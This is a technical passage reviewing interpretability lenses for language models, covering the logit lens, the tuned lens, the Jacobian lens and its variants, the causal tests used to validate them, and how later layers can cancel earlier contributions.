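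| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The correction triples accuracy after the first layer, but most of the shortfall remains. After layer 5, the logit lens is 30.4 points below the model's final accuracy, and the translator recovers 7.6 of those points, or a quarter. After layer 8, it recovers a little over 40% of the shortfall. The affine maps that this training found did not recover the rest, which may be encoded nonlinearly, may still be at other positions, or may not be computed until later layers.

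With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly through layer 4 and fastest from layer 7 to layer 9, where the tuned lens gains 5.3 points per layer. Using only the logit lens on this model would have underestimated accuracy at the early layers but located the steepest rise correctly. The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo or BLOOM, so the same may not hold for those models.

The low figures at the top need care, because always answering "the" would score about as well as the tuned lens does on the embedding. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia. Lucky guesses also affect another of Balogh's results, in which the tuned readout ranked the right token first at some layer for 47% of positions, but the model's final answer was right at only 39%. Some of those early hits must be default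 guesses that happened to be correct, so the other 8% can't all be counted as positions where the model had computed the answer and then lost it.

### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar correction at the same time. They fitted a matrix by linear regression to predict the state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one:

$$\min_A \sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)}\big\|^2.$$

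Here $s$ runs over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. The regression predicts the later state itself rather than the output distribution, and it has no explicit offset. It needs far less computation than the tuned lens's gradient training.

On the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token of the mapped state matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time in early layers. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with the mapping than without it. The contrast was sharper on BERT, a model that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides. In its first ten layers, the unchanged states almost never gave the model's answer. In a manual check of 50 sentences at all layers, 85.4% of the top-five tokens fitted the context with the mapping, compared with 52.8% without it.

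The mappings still worked on other kinds of text. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, the match rate fell by a relative 5.5% to 8% for GPT-2 and hardly changed for BERT.

A constant guess could not produce a match rate of 28%, so early states contain usable information about the output. But the gain could still come from an offset rather than a change of basis, even though the map has no explicit offset term. If one entry of the state is nearly constant across inputs, as some outlier dimensions may be, multiplying it by its column of $A$ adds nearly the same vector every time, which acts as an offset.

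Yom Din and colleagues also replaced one type of sublayer at a time and kept the rest of the later computation. On the 24-layer GPT-2, replacing attention with a linear map at each position did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalizations. With attention replaced, no information can move between positions after the chosen layer. Much of the relevant context must therefore have already reached the final position by that layer, and the later MLPs still processed it in ways a linear map could not match.

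### Two causal tests

A translator could predict the model's output well by using a feature that correlates with the output but that the model itself never uses. Belrose and colleagues designed two tests for this, both of which intervene on the model.

Causal basis extraction begins by finding the directions that matter most to the lens. Let $f$ be the tuned lens at some layer, and let $r(h,v)$ be the state $h$ with its component along the direction $v$ replaced by that component's average. The influence of $v$ is

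$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

An optimizer finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The experimenters then erase each direction from the model's state at that layer, run the later layers, and measure how much the output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Such directions would have meant that the test had failed and the translator was relying on a correlation that plays no part in the model's computation. Every direction had at least a small effect on the model, including those that hardly affected the lens.

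The same direction could still matter to both for different reasons. Erasing it might make "dog" less likely in the readout while changing only the punctuation in the output. Stimulus-response alignment tests for this. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text. They recorded the change in every token's log-probability, once for the lens ($S_t$, the stimulus) and once for the model ($R_t$, the response). The alignment is in effect a weighted correlation:

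$$\mathrm{sim}=\frac{\sum_t w_t (S_t-\bar S)(R_t-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t (S_t-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t w_t (R_t-\bar R)^2}}.$$

The weights $w_t$ are the model's original output probabilities, so thousands of rare tokens don't dominate the result, and $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are weighted means. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. A value near zero would have meant that the lens and the model depended on the same directions, but that changing those directions affected their outputs in unrelated ways.

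These are good tests against spurious features, though both were run on small models. They do not show whether the early state already holds the prediction.

### A map that does the later layers' work

In an example without normalization, a state has two coordinates. After an early layer it is $(x, 0)$, where $x$ is +1 if the text is about France and −1 if it is about Italy. The model has to name the capital, and the second coordinate is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A later MLP looks up the capital and adds $(0, 3x)$. The model then answers correctly with odds of about 20 to 1.

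The logit lens gives even odds at the early layer, which is accurate in the sense that no capital is there yet. Training the tuned lens would lead to

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(x,0)$ into $(x,3x)$ and reproduces the model's output exactly. The translator has learned the table of capitals that the later MLP contains.

This translator also passes both causal tests perfectly. Setting the first coordinate to its average of zero removes the preference for either city from both the lens's output and the model's. Replacing the coordinate with its value from a text about Italy changes both outputs from Paris to Rome. The tests show that the lens reads something the model uses to produce the answer, but this could be either the answer itself or information from which the model later computes it.

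Real translators have plenty of room for such tables. A $d \times d$ matrix can send up to $d$ linearly independent vectors to any targets, and $d$ is 5,120 in Pythia 12B. The simplest case is a common pair of words, such as "Abraham Lincoln". Balogh reports that the prediction of "Lincoln" after "Abraham" is settled after the first layer of GPT-2 small. A translator needs only the current token to produce that readout, because it can learn from the training text which word usually follows "Abraham".

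The documentation of the *Tuned Lens* library describes the method as replacing the last layers of the model with an affine map. This is more accurate than describing the map as a translation between two languages, because the map may do some of the computation of the layers it replaces. The difference doesn't matter in practice for early exiting, where a system skips the remaining layers to save time. With their linear maps, Yom Din and colleagues could skip an average of 3.3 of GPT-2's 24 layers while matching the full model's top token 95% of the time, compared with 1.4 layers without the maps.

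A successful translator shows that an affine map can recover part of the final prediction from the state. The translator works on one position at a time, so the information it needs must already be at that position. Because it is affine, it cannot compute arbitrary combinations of two clues, such as answering "yes" only when exactly one of them is present. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* limits itself to a claim of this kind, treating both lenses as measures of how accessible a prediction is, not of which layers compute it.

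### How much comes from the offset

The success of a trained affine map is also weak evidence by itself that layers share a basis. Belrose and colleagues compare their method to model stitching, in which an affine map joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another with little loss. Separately trained networks have unrelated bases, so an affine map can succeed even where the shared-basis assumption is false. The relevant evidence is how far $A_\ell$ has to move from the identity, and how much worse the readout is when $A_\ell$ is fixed at the identity.

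That comparison needs three readouts at each layer. The improvement from the logit lens to the offset alone measures how much error comes from ignoring later constants. Any further improvement from the full translator comes from the matrix, and includes both changes of basis and computation that later layers would do. The main results of 2023 compare only the logit lens and the full translator, so they don't separate the offset's contribution from the matrix's. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues separated them in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and found that in early layers the matrix is close to the identity and the offset provides nearly all the gain.

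This affects how to read a result from Gupta and colleagues. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that early readouts consist mostly of very common words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them.

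A translator that extracts almost no information from the state would produce the same pattern. It would do best by returning the average output distribution, in which the most likely word is a common one. The guess could therefore come from the translator's offset instead of the model. Gupta and colleagues considered this possibility and gave three arguments against it.

They first showed that the tuned lens gives common words the same average probability as the final output does. Training enforces that match anyway, as the derivative above implies. They also pointed out that common words dominate only in the early layers, even though the same loss applies at every layer. But a default guess should matter less as the state becomes more informative.

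Their third argument, an experiment, is stronger. They retrained the translators while reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. If the reduction applied to the term for "the" at every position, an offset alone should have nearly stopped predicting it, so the result suggests that the states themselves favour it. If the reduction instead removed training positions where "the" was the answer, the model's probabilities at the remaining positions would still have trained the translator to predict it. Feeding each translator an average state would be a more direct test, since any guess that remained could not depend on the input.

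The same uncertainty affects their finding that function words settle early. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. A readout that defaults to "the" will match the model's final prediction in early layers whenever that prediction is "the".

Other results in the same study are harder to attribute to an offset. In the tuned lens readouts for multiple-choice questions, the valid answer letters reached the top ranks by the middle layers, and the choice among them came later. Gupta and colleagues checked this by copying a state from a sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. In three of the four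 models, this switch came near the layer the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B it did not, partly because the readouts ranked "neutral" highly, although it was not one of the options.

A restricted translator offers another way to separate the shares. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) allows only a scale and an offset for each entry of the state, so the translator cannot rotate the state. The improvement over the identity grew with depth in every model, with correlations of at least 0.61, and the paper infers that the mismatch between layers grows too. A simpler explanation is that, in early layers, most of the distance to the final state may be content that later layers have not yet written, which rescaling cannot supply. In later layers, less content is missing, so errors of scale and offset would make up more of the remaining distance.

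On the question of whether information is present, a failure of this restricted lens is a weaker negative result than a failure of a full one, not a stronger one as the paper argues. The restricted map cannot rotate, so it can miss information that is in a rotated basis. Its successes are more informative, because few adjustments were available to produce them.

### Early readouts that differ from the output

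Training a decoder to match the model's final output can hide cases where an early layer's readout is correct but the final answer is wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* raises this objection for its chess network, where some intermediate readouts solve puzzles that the final move does not. Training would penalize a decoder for producing those readouts, so the study uses an untrained lens.

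The objection applies most strongly to disagreements that are common in the training text. On unusual inputs, a translator's prediction can still differ from the final output it was trained to match. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned readouts' accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

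*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar case in which the exact probabilities are known. The inputs are symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states. In Gemma 4 E4B, tuned readouts from early and middle layers came closer to the true next-symbol probabilities than the model's own output did. The translators were trained only to match the model's output, so they could not have learned the true process from their training labels.

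Averaging may explain some of this. The loss is lowest when the readout for a state equals the average output over all inputs that lead to that state. If later layers add errors that can't be predicted from the early state, the average leaves them out and can be more accurate than the output. Even so, a nearly optimal prediction could be recovered from those early layers, which we would not expect if the tuned lens merely copied the output.

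### Where a closer fit does not help

The tuned lens should help most when one wants to know the model's next-token output. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on language models that receive images as a series of vectors, one for each patch. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 points in one combination of models and lowered it in the other three. In a combination of OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, the translators raised the share in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. This is probably because the model's next-token prediction at an image patch need not describe the patch, so a readout closer to that prediction may be a less accurate description of the image.

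*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer for steering, which means adding a vector to a state to change the model's behaviour. On Gemma, the tuned lens raised the readout score for geography prompts at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. But in picking the best of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, the plain lens matched or nearly matched an exhaustive search for four of five types of prompt, and the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the plain lens chose the best layer, 24, while the tuned lens chose layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24.

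According to the paper, a steering vector reaches the output through the model's own normalization and unembedding, which the plain lens uses and the translator alters. A translator can make an answer readable several layers before the model can use it in that form.

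## Tests against intermediate steps known in advance

When a lens is scored by how well its readouts match the model's output, it can score well by anticipating the answer without showing how the model reached it. A more direct test uses prompts for which researchers know what an intermediate state should contain. To complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model presumably has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a lens cannot find it by repeating the input or predicting the output.

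*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) uses such prompts to compare the logit lens, the tuned lens (whose translators learn to match the model's output) and the paper's own method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Most of its results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How the J-lens works

Like the tuned lens, the J-lens multiplies a state by a matrix before decoding it, but its matrix comes from derivatives of the model rather than from training.

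A tiny change to one entry of the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ carries through the later layers, and attention can move it to later positions. The Jacobian $\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the final state at position $t'$ changes with each entry of the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because it depends on how the model uses a concept in that context. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the effects that a concept has in general, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data:

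$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This gives one matrix per layer. The readout is then

$$\mathrm{Jlens}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity gives the logit lens. The two also coincide at the last layer, where a state can affect only its own position. The average Jacobian there is a multiple of the identity, and the normalization removes the multiple. (On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state instead of the last, because including the final layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

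In a sequence of 128 tokens, 8,256 pairs of positions satisfy $t' \ge t$, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them (1.6%). The J-lens therefore ranks the words that a state tends to make the model produce now or later, whereas the logit lens ranks candidates for the next token only.

Each token also has its own direction at each layer, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. The larger a state's dot product with this vector, the higher the token's score. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the normalization gains $\gamma$ in the vector. Researchers can run causal tests by adding, removing or exchanging these vectors inside a running model.

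### Derivatives and regression

The two-coordinate example shows how the three lenses differ. After head H, the state is (3, 0.5), and the MLP then writes (−2.5, 1). Suppose that, in general, this MLP removes five sixths of coordinate 1 and adds 1 to coordinate 2. It turns any state $(x, y)$ into $(x/6,\ y+1)$, so its Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1/6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Lens | State after its correction | A minus B | Favours |
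|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 0.5) | +2.5 | A, about 12 to 1 |
| J-lens | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | Neither |
| Ideal tuned lens | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | B, about 2.7 to 1 |

The J-lens includes the MLP's erasure because the amount erased depends on the state. It leaves out the added 1, which is the same for every input, so its derivative is zero. An ideal tuned lens learns both and reproduces the model's output. The J-lens reading of zero correctly measures what this state passes on to the output, but it is misleading as a prediction.

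A readout based on a derivative can still include later computation. In the earlier example about capitals, the first coordinate $x$ is +1 for France and −1 for Italy, and a later MLP adds $3x$ to the coordinate that favours Paris over Rome. The derivative of $3x$ is 3 everywhere, so the J-lens has the same matrix as the tuned lens and outputs the capital before the MLP has computed it.

Now suppose the MLP adds 3 whenever $x$ is positive and −3 whenever it is negative. The model's answers stay the same, but a tiny change at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ has no effect, so the derivative is zero and the J-lens gives neither city. A least-squares regression of the final state on the earlier one would still give a slope of 3, since France is always paired with Paris.

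*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, attributes the J-lens's advantage to its use of infinitesimal changes, which are too small to make later layers compute associated content. A regression picks up that content as well. The two examples show that this argument works for computations that behave like switches but not for ones that respond in proportion to their input.

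Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a condition under which the distinction disappears. If the states $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is the function that the later layers compute, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope. In the switch example, both sides would be about 2.39 if $x$ followed a standard normal distribution instead of taking only the values +1 and −1, and if the switch were very steep but smooth, so that the derivative exists. The derivative would still be zero at most inputs, but very large at the few near the threshold.

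Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject this account because the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do allow for an error in the equivalence from this source, and on Qwen3-8B they find it is largest in the early layers, where the logit lens most needs correction.

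### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, each a single token. A follow-up, *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, built five similar sets for open models. The first five examples below come from the follow-up, and the arithmetic example comes from Gurnee and colleagues.

| Prompt set | Example | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
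| Multihop facts | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up phones when a woman shops | fame |
| Typo | A reservation at a "resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 | 21, then 42 |

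For each prompt they chose one position and applied each lens there at every layer. An intermediate counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the share of intermediates recovered. To get a single score, they took the area under the curve of pass@$k$ against the logarithm of $k$, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the intermediate first.

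The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multihop facts and association but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. The readout positions in those two sets were a full stop and a line break, where the next token carries little information about the meaning of the text.

On the Mars prompt, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but before 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the depth onward, and sometimes ranked "Mars" lower in the list because the predicted answer displaced it.

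This measure has two limitations. It counts only hits, so returning many irrelevant words alongside the right one would not lower a lens's score. It also uses each lens's best layer, so finding "Mars" at 40% of the depth scores no higher than finding it at 80%.

### Removing and swapping the intermediate

A lens could decode the intermediate correctly even if its vector for the intermediate is not the direction that the model uses to represent it. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by removing the state's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. On multihop prompts, removing the component along the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as removing the component along the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

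That result is partly built in, because the J-lens constructs its vectors from average effects on later states. A swap test is harder to pass, since the intervention must lead to one particular new answer. Let $V=[v_s\ v_t]$ contain the vectors for the original intermediate $s$ and a replacement $t$. The state's coordinates along these vectors are $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for vectors that are not at right angles. Exchanging the two entries of $c$ gives $\sigma(c)$, and the new state is

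$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector in Sonnet 4.5's state changed its answer from 8 to 6. The swap left everything in the state at right angles to those two vectors unchanged.

On 50 two-step factual prompts, J-lens swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

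Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier at the median than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

### The ranking reverses for predicting the output

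Gurnee and colleagues also scored the lenses on how well they matched the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every layer, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this desirable, because the J-lens is not meant to anticipate the output.

The lens that matched the output worst was the best at finding unstated intermediate steps, so a lens's KL divergence from the output isn't a general measure of its quality.

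The lenses disagree by different amounts at different depths:

| Depth | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | No two lenses agree, and none gives meaningful readouts. The vectors of the logit lens and the tuned lens have a cosine of about 0.9, while those of the J-lens are nearly at right angles to both. |
| 38–58% | The J-lens starts to find intermediates, which the logit lens mostly misses. The cosine between their vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7. |
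| 62–92% | The logit lens finds intermediates too, and its readouts move toward those of the J-lens. The tuned lens still differs from both. |
| Last few layers | All three lenses return the model's next-token prediction. |

The cosine is 0.9 in the first third, even though the readouts of the logit lens and the tuned lens differ widely there, because it compares only the matrices and the tuned lens also adds an offset. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to almost zero. They concluded from this that, in early layers, the trained matrix is close to the identity and the offset provides nearly all the improvement.

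Only the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens is independent of the input, although they describe the tuned lens itself as ignoring its input. Its better scores in early layers are therefore not evidence that it has undone a change of basis there. The same may be true of some of the early gains Balogh measured in GPT-2 small, though nobody has separated the effect of the offset from that of the matrix in those figures.

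Gurnee and colleagues find that in later layers the logit lens captures much of the same content as the J-lens, though somewhat less reliably, and is more useful than the tuned lens for inspecting internal computation. This supports the shared-basis assumption for these words in Claude's later layers, where the plain unembedding reveals concepts that the model is not about to output.

### Does the J-lens win by correcting coordinates?

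Gurnee and colleagues present the J-lens as a correction for the different coordinates that layers use. It also differs from the logit lens by including effects on future tokens. Either difference could explain its higher scores.

They tested variants that separate correcting for a change of basis from measuring effects on later predictions. A self-only variant keeps only the pairs with $t'=t$ and blocks attention between positions. It can still correct for a change of basis, but it measures effects only on the current prediction. A future-only variant keeps only the pairs with $t'>t$.

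According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, variants restricted to the current token perform only slightly better than the logit lens, and counting future tokens explains the rest of the improvement. The review gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next token but a likely one a few words later. A lens that looks only for the next token is therefore unlikely to detect it.

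If the review is right, the gain comes mainly from dropping the assumption that a state encodes a prediction of the next token, and less from repairing the shared-basis assumption. This would also fit the J-lens doing much better than the logit lens on the poetry prompts, where the rhyme word comes several tokens after the readout position.

Gurnee and colleagues replied that, in their experience, even the current-token version reads better than the logit lens in earlier layers, such as those in the late middle of the network. The scores could easily miss this difference because an intermediate often remains in the state until later layers, where the logit lens can find it, and pass@$k$ gives full credit for finding it there. The reply is plausible but is based on impressions. Scoring this version separately at each layer would settle the question.

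The paper's own summary describes the results as fairly consistent across variants. The number of prompts also matters little. A J-lens fitted on ten prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and fitting it on 1,000 improved it only modestly.

### Replications on open models

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts and tested it on newly written versions of the six sets. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Association scored poorly, but the reviewer still counts it as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. Poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model was too weak.

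The multihop result first looked weakly positive, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy and that the vectors for pairs such as France and Paris were closely related. In that case, changing "France" would also change "Paris" directly. The Claude experiments provide better evidence because the intermediate swap took effect earlier in them.

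*JLence*, an independent reproduction run on a Mac, covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, while the logit lens did so only at layer 31. But "Paris" is the final answer, and finding the answer early is also what counts against the tuned lens. The J-lens also ranked "France", the intermediate step, just below "Paris", which is better evidence.

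The reversed ranking for predicting the output did not hold in all of these models. The J-lens's top token matched the model's own in 10.7% of cases at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers.

*JLence* also found that the vectors were less specific than their labels. Replacing "France" with "China" in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B changed the model's answer for the capital of France to Beijing, but it also changed the answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing. The "France" vector apparently represented something closer to "European country". The 40 main J-lens directions in this model also mattered little more for multi-step reasoning than random directions did. Removing them lowered the model's score by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for removing 40 random directions.

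In an informal test on GPT-2, the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence about intermediate steps, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the output poorly, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. However, the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where its averaging should have helped. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank for the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, evidently because a few extreme states at the start of each text had distorted the matrix.

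Results on newer small models are closer to those on Claude. *J-Space* (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word in layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but it shows the difference in timing that the pass@$k$ scores don't measure.

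### Making the early layers readable

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lens fails to read.

The R-lens is meant to reduce the error by changing how derivatives pass backward through the model. It treats the normalization divisors as constants, much as DLA does with the final one. Where an activation function has the form $f(z)=z\,g(z)$, it also holds $g(z)$ constant, which replaces the derivative $f'(z)$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$.

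The R-lens recovered more intermediate steps than the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested, when scores were averaged over layers instead of taken from the best layer. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens recovered "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first recovered it at layer 14. Removing R-lens directions for the intermediate steps also reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions did on nearly all models.

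The follow-up concludes that early layers clearly contain content of this kind. There is good evidence that they contain something the model uses to reach the answer, but weaker evidence that they already represent "Japan" itself. In the switch example, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is 3 at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$, whereas the derivative is 0 at both. Replacing the derivative with the ratio would therefore make the capital readable before the model looks it up. Similarly, the R-lens may get "Japan" from "sushi" by including an association that later layers compute. The ablations can't rule this out, for the same reason that the causal tests of the tuned lens couldn't.

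### Query Lens

The same derivatives can correct readouts of a single vector that a model adds to the stream. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's states as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers often interpret such a feature by multiplying its vector by the unembedding, which shows only the feature's direct effect on the output.

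Later layers also read the vector and change what they write in response. Because each attention or MLP block adds its output to the stream, the Jacobian of block $k$ is $I+J_k$, where the identity $I$ comes from the skip connection. For three later blocks, the product is

$$(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)=I+J_1+J_2+J_3+J_2J_1+J_3J_1+J_3J_2+J_3J_2J_1.$$

Each term is one route to the output. $J_2$ is the route where only block 2 responds to the feature, and $J_3J_1$ is the route where block 1 responds and block 3 then responds to that change. The logit lens keeps only $I$, while Query Lens keeps every term. In the two-coordinate example, H's vector is (3, 0), which contributes +3 to A minus B with only $I$. Including the MLP's response changes the vector to (0.5, 0), which contributes +0.5.

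Query Lens uses derivatives from a run on a reference input instead of the J-lens's average over 1,000 prompts. It also comes with a test that has a known answer. Lee and colleagues turned each feature up during runs on 100 neutral prompts, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. They then counted how many of those tokens were among the 25 that each lens had named:

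| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Query Lens did best on every model, although its 95% confidence interval overlaps with the logit lens's on the two larger ones. Its relative advantage was greater in earlier layers, where a feature has more blocks left to pass through, as expected if the missing routes cause part of the logit lens's error. Still, it correctly identified only about two to four of the 25 tokens. A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and turning a feature up is a large change.

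The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens here. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training on whole states, which combine many features and differ in length and structure from a single feature's vector.

### What the J-lens assumes

The J-lens replaces the logit lens's assumptions with others, including linearity. It applies the same matrix to every state at a layer, regardless of how the later layers respond to each one. Yan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, the resulting error grows with distance from the output. The J-lens is therefore least accurate in the early layers, where the logit lens also fails.

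Averaging assumes that a concept has similar effects in different contexts. If a direction promotes A in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero and the J-lens shows nothing, although the direction matters every time. Ostrow and colleagues make this precise. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

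Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on later states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). By this account, the topic of a document should show up well because it affects many later words in the same way. A word's grammatical type should show up badly, because its effect changes from one position to the next. (Their definition includes only later positions, so strictly it describes the future-only variant.)

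They also show, on four open language models, that the average Jacobian can look very different from any individual Jacobian. Yan and colleagues found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. In their tests, the J-lens recovers intermediates better when it averages over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, evidently because including the rest dilutes the signal.

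Like the logit lens and the tuned lens, the J-lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. It returned the fragment "black" in a scenario involving blackmail and "phot" for photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a template lens, which averages the states just before a given word in passages written to lead up to it. On 126 multihop prompts, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediates of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens sometimes returned the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

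## Later layers that cancel earlier contributions

Direct logit attribution (DLA) credits each component with everything it wrote, even if a later component cancels it. Trained models do not always satisfy the persistence assumption, which rules out such cancellation.

### Why a model might clear directions

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that later layers might free some space in the residual stream by clearing vectors that only the early layers need. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers therefore outnumber the entries by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in the later layers that read from the stream. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless another layer deletes it.

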